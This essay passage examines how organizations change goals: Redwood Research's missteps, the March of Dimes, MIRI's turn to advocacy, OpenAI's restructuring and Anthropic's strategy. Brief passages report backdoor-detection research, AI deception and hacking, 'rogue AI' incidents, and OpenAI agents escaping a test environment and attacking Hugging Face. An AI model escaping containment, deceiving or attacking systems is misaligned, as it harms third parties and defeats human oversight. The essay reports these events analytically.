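Shlegeris and Greenblatt think Redwood should have started with smaller tests. Shlegeris would have begun with a one-month project that produced something tangible, assuming the team's first attempt would be bad. In interpretability, they would have run the simplest informative experiments that nobody had tried, then moved on to harder ones. Shlegeris also says that Redwood should not have done interpretability at all and should have thought harder about what would be needed to make AI safe.

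They also regret not comparing their methods with simple alternatives early enough. When they tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), they began with complicated methods and were slow to discover that simple ones did better. This happened even though a Redwood Research staff member had warned about the same mistake in October 2021, writing that new techniques often look better than old ones only because researchers have an incentive not to use the old ones properly.

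Greenblatt says that many of Redwood's mistakes in interpretability happened because its researchers weren't very good and had poor instincts about what to prioritize and when to give up. But Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has since overcorrected and now takes on too few ambitious projects. If so, Redwood may be passing over projects worth trying because of the lesson it drew from stopping too late.

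Greenblatt and Shlegeris also accuse the wider field of changing its goals without saying so. Greenblatt points to an old post about the views of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which discussed translating entire models into code people could understand. He thinks researchers later gave up on this goal with little public discussion. Shlegeris accepts that interpretability may be worth doing for other reasons, but wants people to acknowledge when they have changed goals.

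This charge is hard to prove because, as Greenblatt admits, it is unclear exactly what people meant to promise. It is also less true than when the two recorded the conversation in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of aim that December, and Lindsey announced the Anthropic team's new priorities a year later.

### The outside critique

An anonymous critique of Redwood, posted in March 2023, gives an outside account of some of the same events. By then Redwood had received about $21 million, roughly a third of it to run a shared office. It had employed up to fifteen researchers at a time, and around ten people had left, some of them laid off. The critics thought the research was underwhelming for the money. They estimated that Redwood could have produced at least as much research of the same quality for $4 million to $8 million over two years.

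The critics called the failure of Redwood's adversarial training project unsurprising, because hundreds of researchers had already spent nearly a decade trying to make AI systems robust to adversarial attacks, with little success. They did not object to the choice of problem, but they thought a better search of earlier research, or advice from specialists, might have given Redwood a new idea or saved it time. They blamed two disruptive changes of direction partly on a shortage of senior machine-learning researchers. But they praised Redwood for being willing to change, and said they had seen many other organizations get stuck on one poor agenda.

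Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that almost any ambitious project that fails can look like an obvious mistake afterwards. People had advised Steinhardt against many of the projects that later turned out best. But Steinhardt agreed that Redwood had made the work too hard by trying to defend against any kind of attack while using a definition of failure that depended on human judgement, when it should have started with the simplest possible case.

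Steinhardt's point about hindsight is fair, but it excuses the choice of project more than the delay in recognising that the project was failing. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, defended the organization differently, saying that most of its expected value lay in futures where it would produce more research per dollar than it had so far. A young organization can reasonably hope for this, but a permanently failing one could say the same every year.

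Redwood's critics and its leaders agree that it expanded before it knew which approach would work. The critics put the cost at 25% to 30% of its spending. The two sides disagree about the cause. The critics stress the lack of senior staff, while Shlegeris stresses oversized projects and too little thought about which work would matter. Both explanations could be right, but neither comes from a neutral source. The critics were anonymous, so readers could not easily check their interests.

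People also tend to describe their own mistakes in ways that favour them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt present themselves as more willing than others to admit that a goal has failed. They were also looking back after Redwood had found more success with research on containing potentially untrustworthy AI systems, which makes the earlier failures easier to describe as lessons. Shlegeris admits to forgetting some details. The staff's September 2022 statement is better evidence on the first project because they wrote it before they knew how Redwood's later work would turn out.

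## Goal succession: taking up a new goal openly

In goal succession, an organization reaches its old goal, gives it up or finds it out of reach, then openly adopts a new one. Shlegeris wanted interpretability researchers to be open in this way when they had changed goals. Goal displacement and mission drift happen without any such announcement. Critics accuse OpenAI of mission drift, which is a gradual change in the mission, usually towards money. Openness matters most to supporters, because a donor who hears that a laboratory has given up research for campaigning can ask why, judge the answer and stop giving, rather than unknowingly continuing to donate for the old goal.

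An open change can still be a bad one. For example, managers can announce a new goal and explain it well even though they chose it because it keeps everyone employed.

### The March of Dimes after polio

The classic case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American polio charity founded in 1938 by Franklin Roosevelt, who had the disease, and the lawyer Basil O'Connor. The foundation raised money by asking ordinary people for ten cents each in a campaign called the March of Dimes, which later became the organization's name. It paid for Jonas Salk's research on a vaccine. By 1955 it had also spent $233 million on care for polio patients, and more than 80% of patients had received significant help from it. After Salk's vaccine proved effective that year, the foundation had to close or find a new agenda, as Baghdady and Maddock (2008) describe in *Marching to a Different Mission*.

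The sociologist David Sills was studying the foundation's volunteers at the time for his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. According to Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, he asked what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills expected the foundation to find a new goal, partly because many volunteers' motives did not depend on polio. Some had joined because polio had struck their families, but many had joined because a friend or neighbour asked them, and they saw the work as a service to their town or as a new way for ordinary people to tackle a health problem together.

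The volunteers also had skills they could use against another disease. O'Connor built up more than 3,100 county chapters, whose members knew how to run a collection and deliver aid. In 1950 a group of women in Phoenix invented the Mothers' March, and the national office began spreading it across the country the next year. Because the chapters were all branches of one organization, headquarters could give them all a new goal.

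In 1958 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis dropped the disease from its name and announced a programme against arthritis, birth defects and diseases caused by viruses. Baghdady and Maddock recount that donations fell, volunteers left and the public lost interest, but that the foundation recovered after it narrowed its work to birth defects. This suggests that Sills was half right, since the volunteers' loyalty could survive the loss of polio but not a programme too broad to have a clear purpose. Some decline was probably unavoidable, though, because few causes could frighten parents as much as polio epidemics had.

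### The YMCA and the Temperance Union

The Young Men's Christian Association changed its goals without a success like Salk's forcing it to. In a 1963 article, Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton traced its shift from evangelism among young men in cities to sports, classes and other services for almost anyone. They pointed to its reliance on fees, which meant that local branches soon learned what people would pay for. The branches were also free to experiment, the official aims were broad, and the staff had no strong professional creed tying them to the old methods. Parts of this history look more like drift towards revenue than succession, since no single announcement marked the change.

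The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had campaigned against alcohol since 1874, kept its goal of abstinence after the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, even though middle-class Americans had come to accept drinking. Joseph Gusfield's 1955 study compared the occupations of local leaders' husbands over several decades and found that the leaders came increasingly from lower-status families. The study also described how the union's members, who had once tried to help poor drinkers, became mostly indignant at respectable ones.

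The temperance union lost standing, but that doesn't show that it was wrong or that organizations ought to adapt. Alcohol kept killing people after Prohibition ended in 1933, and a temperance society that switched to running gymnasiums would have left those deaths for others to prevent. The YMCA adapted and prospered, but its founders would have wanted to know how many of its members became Christians.

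### New goals from the neighbours

Organizations often take their new goals from one another. For *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014) followed 155 charities in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 into the 1990s. They recorded the activities and groups of people that each mission statement mentioned. They also asked managers which other charities they exchanged information, staff or clients with, and at which ones they knew someone personally.

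A charity's mission statement tended to move towards those of its contacts. With a charity's earlier statement held constant, its odds of listing an activity four years later were about thirteen times as high if all its contacts listed it as if none did, and about 2.4 times as high if a third did. Reliance on donations or government money had no predictive value overall. But most statements changed little, and when the researchers looked at the activities one at a time, contacts had a clear effect on only three of eight. The sample included only charities that survived, so it can't show whether changing goals helped them survive.

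Koch and colleagues could not determine why charities followed their contacts. The charities may have learned about real needs from them, or just grown used to their contacts' views. This uncertainty matters in a field as small as AI safety. If five laboratories turn to policy in the same year, they may have reached the same conclusion separately or followed one another. If they followed one another, their agreement is weak evidence that policy is the better goal.

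### Four tests of a justified succession

Survival and popularity are poor guides to whether a new goal was the right one, so it helps to look at how the organization chose it. A justified succession should pass four tests:

1. The organization says plainly what became of the old goal.
2. The new goal follows from the mission that people had supported.
3. The organization has some advantage in pursuing it.
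4. Its leaders considered closing and passing the money on.

The last test is the easiest to forget, because every other option leaves the people making the decision with a job.

The polio foundation was open about its old goal. According to *Toward Greater Victories*, a newspaper report on the new programme, it could cite a vaccine, and it promised to keep helping polio patients for as long as they needed care. Working on birth defects fitted the foundation's mission if that mission was to protect children from disabling disease, though donors had only heard about polio. Arthritis fitted less well because it mostly affects older people and already had its own charity. The foundation's advantages were its chapters and its experience of funding both research and patient care.

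It is harder to tell whether O'Connor seriously considered closing. Time's *Dimes, Right Wheel!* quotes O'Connor as saying that the plans for a new programme had been "many years in the making". This may have been ordinary foresight, or O'Connor may have decided that the organization would continue before anyone asked the donors.

### MIRI, from speeding up AI to stopping it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has changed course repeatedly since Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000. The table follows the history in MIRI's strategy update (2024) and separates changes of goal from changes of approach.

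| Period | Main effort | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI | |
| From about 2003 | Working out how to align such AI with human values | Goal |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities interested in existential risk and clear reasoning | Approach |
| 2013 to 2016 | Mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason | Approach |
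| 2017 to 2020 | New research with more engineering | Approach |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan and publishing its views | Approach |
| From 2023 | Persuading governments and the public to halt development | Goal |

MIRI's founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, which implied that they should build a superhuman machine as soon as possible. After studying the question, Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong and reversed the organization's course. In 2013, MIRI reduced its public outreach to do more mathematics, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its latest change went in the opposite direction.

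From 2017, MIRI's main research effort was to find new foundations for AI that people could align. This work avoided gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks. MIRI kept most of it private because it feared helping others build dangerous systems. In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results.

A year later Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky, its leading figures, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, partly because it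 had already received strong support and partly because it had no settled plan to offer donors.

In 2023 MIRI settled on a new goal, an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood how to make it safe. It thought efforts to reach such an agreement were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had become more willing to listen after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

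### How MIRI does on the tests

MIRI has been unusually frank about its old goal, stating on its page about itself that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". But Soares's three explanations have very different consequences, and outsiders can't choose among them because they haven't seen most of the work. If the team executed a good idea badly, someone else might succeed with it, just as Warren succeeded by using a better stain, but that person would need to know what MIRI had tried.

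MIRI's public description of itself also lagged slightly behind its change of strategy, which it dates to 2023. In November of that year, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, opened his *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum by saying that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI announced the change within weeks.

The new goal follows from MIRI's stated mission, which is to make the long-term future go well and get humanity safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If nobody can align such systems in time, the logical next step is to stop them from being built. But in 2000, given what the founders then believed, the same mission supported building them as fast as possible. A mission that has supported both that and a ban rules out very little. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed in 1961 that official goals are purposely vague,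 and Koch and colleagues note that vagueness can leave staff free to start programmes they personally believe in.

The most disputed point is whether MIRI has an advantage in public persuasion. Lisa Thiergart, a member of its own staff, raised it first, in a dissent included in the 2024 update. Thiergart accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run was research, and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and work on problems such as safety standards that regulators could use. Thiergart thought technical arguments for government scientists and company leaders were needed more than philosophical ones for the public. Thiergart also expected more from influencing those company leaders than from major regulation in the next one to three years, and nearly three years later there is no international halt.

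In an account of its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) acknowledged that it was relatively new to communications and policy. American tax law also restricts its lobbying because it is a charity, so it has to leave some advocacy to other groups. Dozens of other AI safety organizations also worked on policy and advocacy.

MIRI's public communication has had mixed but not negligible results. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Transformer's *Book Review* concluded that the book was not the masterpiece that might jolt the world into action.

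A new technical governance team came closer to what Thiergart had asked for. It drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and studied how governments could monitor the chips needed to build it. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) reported that the team had six new papers going to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The team's work draws on technical knowledge that most campaigners lack.

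There is little evidence that MIRI considered closing. The 2020 update listed three possible futures, in all of which MIRI continued to exist: housing a variety of research approaches, committing to a new one, or carrying old ideas forward in another form. The 2024 update compared strategies that MIRI could follow, but did not discuss whether another organization could do more with its money. Yet MIRI had ties to suitable candidates. It had helped set up a shared office for groups such as Redwood Research, and it often sent them job applicants.

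Closing would also have had drawbacks. Yudkowsky could have written the *TIME* article without an institute, but the book needed a team, and MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than it received in income. MIRI's leaders may have weighed closing against continuing in private, but donors would have found it easier to trust the decision if they had seen the comparison.

### Whether supporters could leave

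Supporters knew about the change, but for a long time their reaction could have little effect on MIRI. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 gave it enough money to skip fundraisers for six years, and at the end of 2024 it still had $16 million, enough for about two years. A year before it asked for donations in earnest, MIRI warned readers that it did not know how many funders of its alignment research would also fund communications and policy. Donors could decline to give again, but they could not take back what they had given when research was the plan, though those who gave in 2021 knew that the plan was in doubt.

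In December 2025, MIRI tested donors' support for the new goal with a fundraiser that aimed for $6 million, including a matching grant. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, which secured the full $1.6 million match but left the fundraiser short of its target. Generous donations followed in 2026. The shortfall might mean that old supporters disliked the new goal, but MIRI might also have been out of practice after six years without appeals, or have set the target too high.

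Some potential donors wanted to see a record of results first. In a forum discussion of the fundraiser, one asked which past projects had succeeded, which had failed, and what they showed about the team's competence. An employee of MIRI (2025) answered that the failed research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee considered the earlier mathematical research and the book clear successes, but could offer no comparison to help outsiders judge future projects, because MIRI planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. The employee also called MIRI "nearly a ship of Theseus", a reference to the ship whose planks were all replaced. The answer was honest, but MIRI remains hard to evaluate because each new goal makes its old results less relevant, leaving donors without a track record for the work they are being asked to fund.

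### Did MIRI give up on research too soon?

One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update thought that a new concept could bring rapid progress in alignment within ten years, and worried that MIRI's hopelessness would discourage people from trying. By the commenter's estimate, only ten to twenty people had ever attacked the problem with original ideas, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. Progress that looks impossible may only need a different concept. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through, until Einstein showed that they could do without it.

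Kitcher and Zollman made this argument for diversity, and it is somewhat persuasive here. Yudkowsky is so well known that a verdict from MIRI reaches nearly everyone in the field, just as a run of bad results reaches everyone in Zollman's fully connected group. But the argument supports having more researchers with different assumptions, and they need not work at MIRI. It also provides no criterion for when to abandon a line of research, which was Feyerabend's complaint about Lakatos.

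MIRI gave alignment research a lower priority because it thought the work might not finish in time. In late 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll on when AI would match people in all areas, and their median answer was nine years. If that is right, a research programme that needs ten years has about a 50% chance of finishing too late. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and argued that people should not attempt alignment at all until they have found ways to make themselves more intelligent. Other staff were more hopeful, and MIRI continued to support a small amount of alignment research.

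### The belief that did not change

A deeper criticism is that MIRI has revised its plans many times but not the view of AI behind them. *More Was Possible*, Collier's September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". It points out that Yudkowsky had worked out the core of the argument by 2008, when he expected programmers to write an advanced AI by hand. Developers now train neural networks on human writing, and his conclusion is the same. The book treats the fact that AI systems are "grown, not crafted" as a reason to expect alien goals, but Yudkowsky had predicted alien goals for crafted systems too.

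In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, Collier agreed that the review had overstated how much the book relies on an extremely rapid intelligence explosion. But Collier maintained that the book's story makes sense only if the first generally capable AI differs radically from earlier systems. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise treats the book's main premises as open questions.

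The employee who answered the donors also answered this criticism, saying that Yudkowsky's case never depended on how people would build AI. Someone playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Training a system that nobody understands only makes the problem harder than it would have been with hand-written code.

That is a fair reply about individual moves, but a player who is losing to Stockfish can usually see the position getting worse by the middle of the game. In a discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, a commenter similarly argued that scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 need not predict tomorrow's weather, but should have something to say about 2040 and 2070. The employee did offer some forecasts that had come true, including deception and hacking by AI systems. Such behaviour supports the view that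 AI is dangerous, but many researchers who think people can avoid extinction also expected it, so it does little to show that disaster is nearly certain.

MIRI changed its mind about the problem early, abandoning its founding belief within about three years. Since then, all its revisions have concerned what to do about the danger, and its estimate of that danger has stayed the same or risen. The 2020 failure followed this pattern. Soares wrote that losing hope in MIRI's own research had not made its leaders any less pessimistic about everyone else's.

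### Candour or a mission that survives any result

One commenter on the 2024 update praised the humility it must have taken for one of the original alignment organizations to put policy ahead of research. The evidence supports this praise as far as research is concerned, since MIRI's leaders gave up work they had chosen themselves, said so publicly, and published a colleague's objection to what they did next. Few of the organizations in Staw's or Meyer and Zucker's research did anything similar.

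A less generous reading is that no research result could have led MIRI to close. Success in alignment research would have been a reason to expand it. When the research went badly, MIRI took this as a sign that the danger was greater and the public needed to hear about it. Both readings can be true, since people can be sincere about each failure and still belong to an organization that always finds a reason to continue. MIRI would answer that the danger is growing, and that an organization that believes this should not close just because one plan failed. That is a good answer if MIRI is better placed than others to carry out the next plan, and Thiergart and the donors wanted more evidence of this.

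The campaign for a halt may also be harder to judge than the research was. By late 2026 MIRI could point to calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees, but in the same sentence it mentioned a series of incidents with rogue AI, which may have changed more minds than any book. In May and June it had begun a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which also covers jobs, privacy and robots, hoping to attract readers who do not yet worry about extinction. Its audience could grow for years without bringing a treaty any closer. In late 2025, about two years after putting communications first, MIRI was still planning to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked.

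## Mission drift: when the mission gives way to revenue

Mission drift is the gradual move towards whatever brings in money. It happens without an announcement, whereas MIRI told its supporters when it gave up research for campaigning. Tremblay-Boire's *Change Can Be Good* describes two ways this happens. In administrative drift, fundraising and management crowd out the work itself. In programmatic drift, managers take on work that does not fit the mission because somebody will pay for it.

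Reducing one kind of drift can increase the other. Suppose a laboratory has eight funders, and the proposals and reports for each take three weeks of a senior researcher's year. The laboratory loses 24 weeks of research, but it can refuse any one funder's pet project and still have seven other funders. With a single funder it loses only three weeks, but it can hardly refuse if that funder wants a new programme.

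Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in 1978 that organizations depend on whoever controls their resources and will change their goals whenever survival requires it, which would make mission drift normal.

### Evidence from other nonprofits

The economist Burton Weisbrod thought commercial income was especially dangerous and argued in 2004 that nonprofits should get out of commercial ventures. In 1997, for example, the American Medical Association agreed to endorse Sunbeam's home health products in return for royalties, without testing them. After doctors protested, the association backed out and paid Sunbeam $9.9 million to settle the resulting lawsuit.

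Broader research gives less reason to worry about sales. Karen Froelich's 1999 review found stronger signs of goal displacement from donations and government money than from commercial income. This seems plausible, because a foundation may ask a museum to change its exhibitions, while a customer buying a ticket doesn't. In 2006, Debra Minkoff and Walter Powell treated drift as one of several possible responses to pressure. A nonprofit can also broaden its mission without giving up its original purpose.

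Tremblay-Boire asked 52 randomly chosen Canadian charities about their funders. Fifteen said a funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one. Only three had complied, and one of those later changed back. Charities may not like to admit they gave in, so the true number could be higher. Of the 22 that found money harder to get than five years earlier, six often or always had trouble balancing funding with their mission, compared with two of the other 22, but the groups are too small to rule out chance.

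*Serve or Conserve*, a study of 196 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2005 and 2015, found that an orientation towards needy people led charities to spend more after the 2008 recession, even though caution would have protected their finances. Koch and colleagues had also found that reliance on donations or government money did not predict changes in mission statements. Mission drift is therefore far from inevitable. But none of this research covers a nonprofit whose commercial arm grew from nothing to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as OpenAI's did.

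### OpenAI's founding argument

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) gave an argument with three premises:

- AI may eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, though nobody can predict when.
- When that comes within reach, a leading institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and a nonprofit without financial obligations is well placed to do so.
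- The benefits should be spread widely, so researchers should publish their work and OpenAI should share any patents.

The premise about advanced AI has held up best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and once worked at OpenAI, reports that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors.

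The nonprofit premise had a financial weakness from the start. Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. But the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and by March 2019 OpenAI said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff (OpenAI, 2019). A nonprofit cannot sell shares in its profits, so OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

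OpenAI justified this by arguing that independence would not help if it could not afford to do the research, and it was right about the cost. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by 2024, over thirteen times what the original donors had pledged. Donors seem unlikely to have given that much to a laboratory with no products.

This argument shows that a leading AI laboratory needs investors, but not that OpenAI had to be one, although its founders had wanted that since 2015. In 2019, OpenAI still treated leadership as something it could give up. It said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize.

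OpenAI also required investors and employees to sign an agreement that the mission came before their returns, and it barred board members with a financial stake from voting when the two conflicted. It said it would focus exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products". Four months later it named Microsoft its preferred partner for commercializing that technology. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that there was no contradiction, since licences would fund the mission and OpenAI would refuse any that conflicted with it. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022.

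### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many were about to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

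During the crisis, OpenAI's chief strategy officer reportedly told one of those directors, Helen Toner, that she had violated her duties by voting for the dismissal. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that under the nonprofit structure her duty was to humanity, not to shareholders.

A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that a loss of trust, not worries about product safety, had caused the dismissal. The crisis was therefore not simply a contest between safety and profit, but it showed that the board's legal power had little effect when almost everyone with a stake in the company opposed it. Meyer and Zucker would have expected the employees to side with the organization that paid them.

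### The 2025 restructuring and its conditions

In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company without profit caps. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had also petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

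OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main conditions of the restructuring. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, examined what outsiders could learn about those conditions.

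| Condition | What outsiders knew by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors while it keeps a special class of shares | All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | OpenAI had not said publicly which decisions this covers |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | The committee had formally asked for two delays |
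| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | OpenAI had not named one |
| The company provides the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs | Nobody was known to work full-time on overseeing the company |
| The company reports publicly on its mission each year | The first report was due soon |

The nonprofit can still appoint and remove every director. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, confuses shares with control when he writes, in an article that Claims Journal (2026) republished, that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. His stronger objection is that the same people sit on both boards, so they are largely overseeing themselves.

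Another critic, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged from a 2026 trial, where Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Outsiders don't know which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

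A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Around 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI had told the committee about warning signs dating back to May.

The restructuring also changed how OpenAI would share its benefits. Suppose the profit caps had entitled investors to a total of $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. If the company became worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the caps, but only $2.6 trillion with its new 26% stake. If the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps and $130 billion with the stake. The new arrangement is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI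 becomes an ordinary large company, but much worse if it builds the kind of AI its founders had in mind, which is when sharing would matter most.

### The missing word "safely"

American nonprofits describe their mission in their annual tax forms. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of OpenAI's mission in these forms year by year.

| Tax year | Main change in wording |
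|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share its plans |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds that its AI "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | Cuts everything except the aim "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

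Altman signed the 2024 form, which omitted the word "safely", in November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring. Ebrahim noticed the omission and took it as a sign that profit now came before safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that every earlier form had contained the word, but OpenAI did not add it until the 2022 form. The forms before that did mention safe AI. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

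OpenAI had already used the short version when it announced the capped-profit company in 2019, but followed it with a plan to achieve this mainly by trying to build safe AI. The form states only the aim. This is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety, but it creates a practical problem because directors may consider only the mission when they decide about safety, and the mission as written no longer mentions it.

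The phrase about financial return is better evidence of drift. OpenAI kept it on its forms through 2023, although its subsidiary had by then owed investors a return for four years.

A smaller change has received less attention. In December 2015, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) both quoted the founders as wanting AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The announcement on OpenAI's website now reads "as possible", without "safely". There may be an innocent explanation, but there is none on the page.

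### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI has changed its safety teams often. In 2023 it created a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ebrahim's article also cites a report that OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team.

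OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, to streamline the company before selling shares to the public. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added that nobody seemed to have lost a job but no single team now had the whole picture.

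OpenAI replied the next day that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story, and Constantin's outlet admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Who judges the risks together matters more. A model's hacking and AI research abilities might each be acceptable alone but dangerous in combination. Three specialists could each approve such a model unless someone has the authority and time to consider the combination. Jain may be that person, in which case the change may have done little harm.

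### Must a safety-minded company stay at the frontier?

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they worried about safety, yet it now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful development is possible and gives its rivals reasons to copy it. The argument needs four premises:

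1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company takes part.
2. The careful company has much more influence if its models are among the best.
3. It will use that influence for safety even when this costs it money or its lead.
4. The improvement in safety outweighs the harm of making the whole field go faster.

Amodei's evidence of influence on other companies comes mainly from hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices.

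Amodei concedes that the race to the top also works for companies behind the leader, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards AI far more capable than people. That is a bad tradeoff if even the best practices are inadequate.

The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody has measured. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of getting there first, the overall chance is 68%. Without Anthropic, the others might feel less pressure and take more care. If that raised their chance of success to 65%, Anthropic should stay in the race,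 but if it raised it to 70%, Anthropic should leave. A difference of five percentage points reverses the answer, and someone who works at Anthropic has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

The argument is also hard to test, because a company that wants influence and a company that wants revenue will mostly do the same things. Both will hire the best researchers, raise as much money as they can and try to build the best model. They should act differently when safety measures threaten their lead. If Anthropic always chose to protect its lead in such cases, that would count against the argument. So would evidence that rivals copy only the practices that are easy to adopt, or that Anthropic's new models make rivals speed up more than its example makes them careful.

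Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a separate question from whether staying at the frontier has worked, and he does not name a result that would show it had failed.

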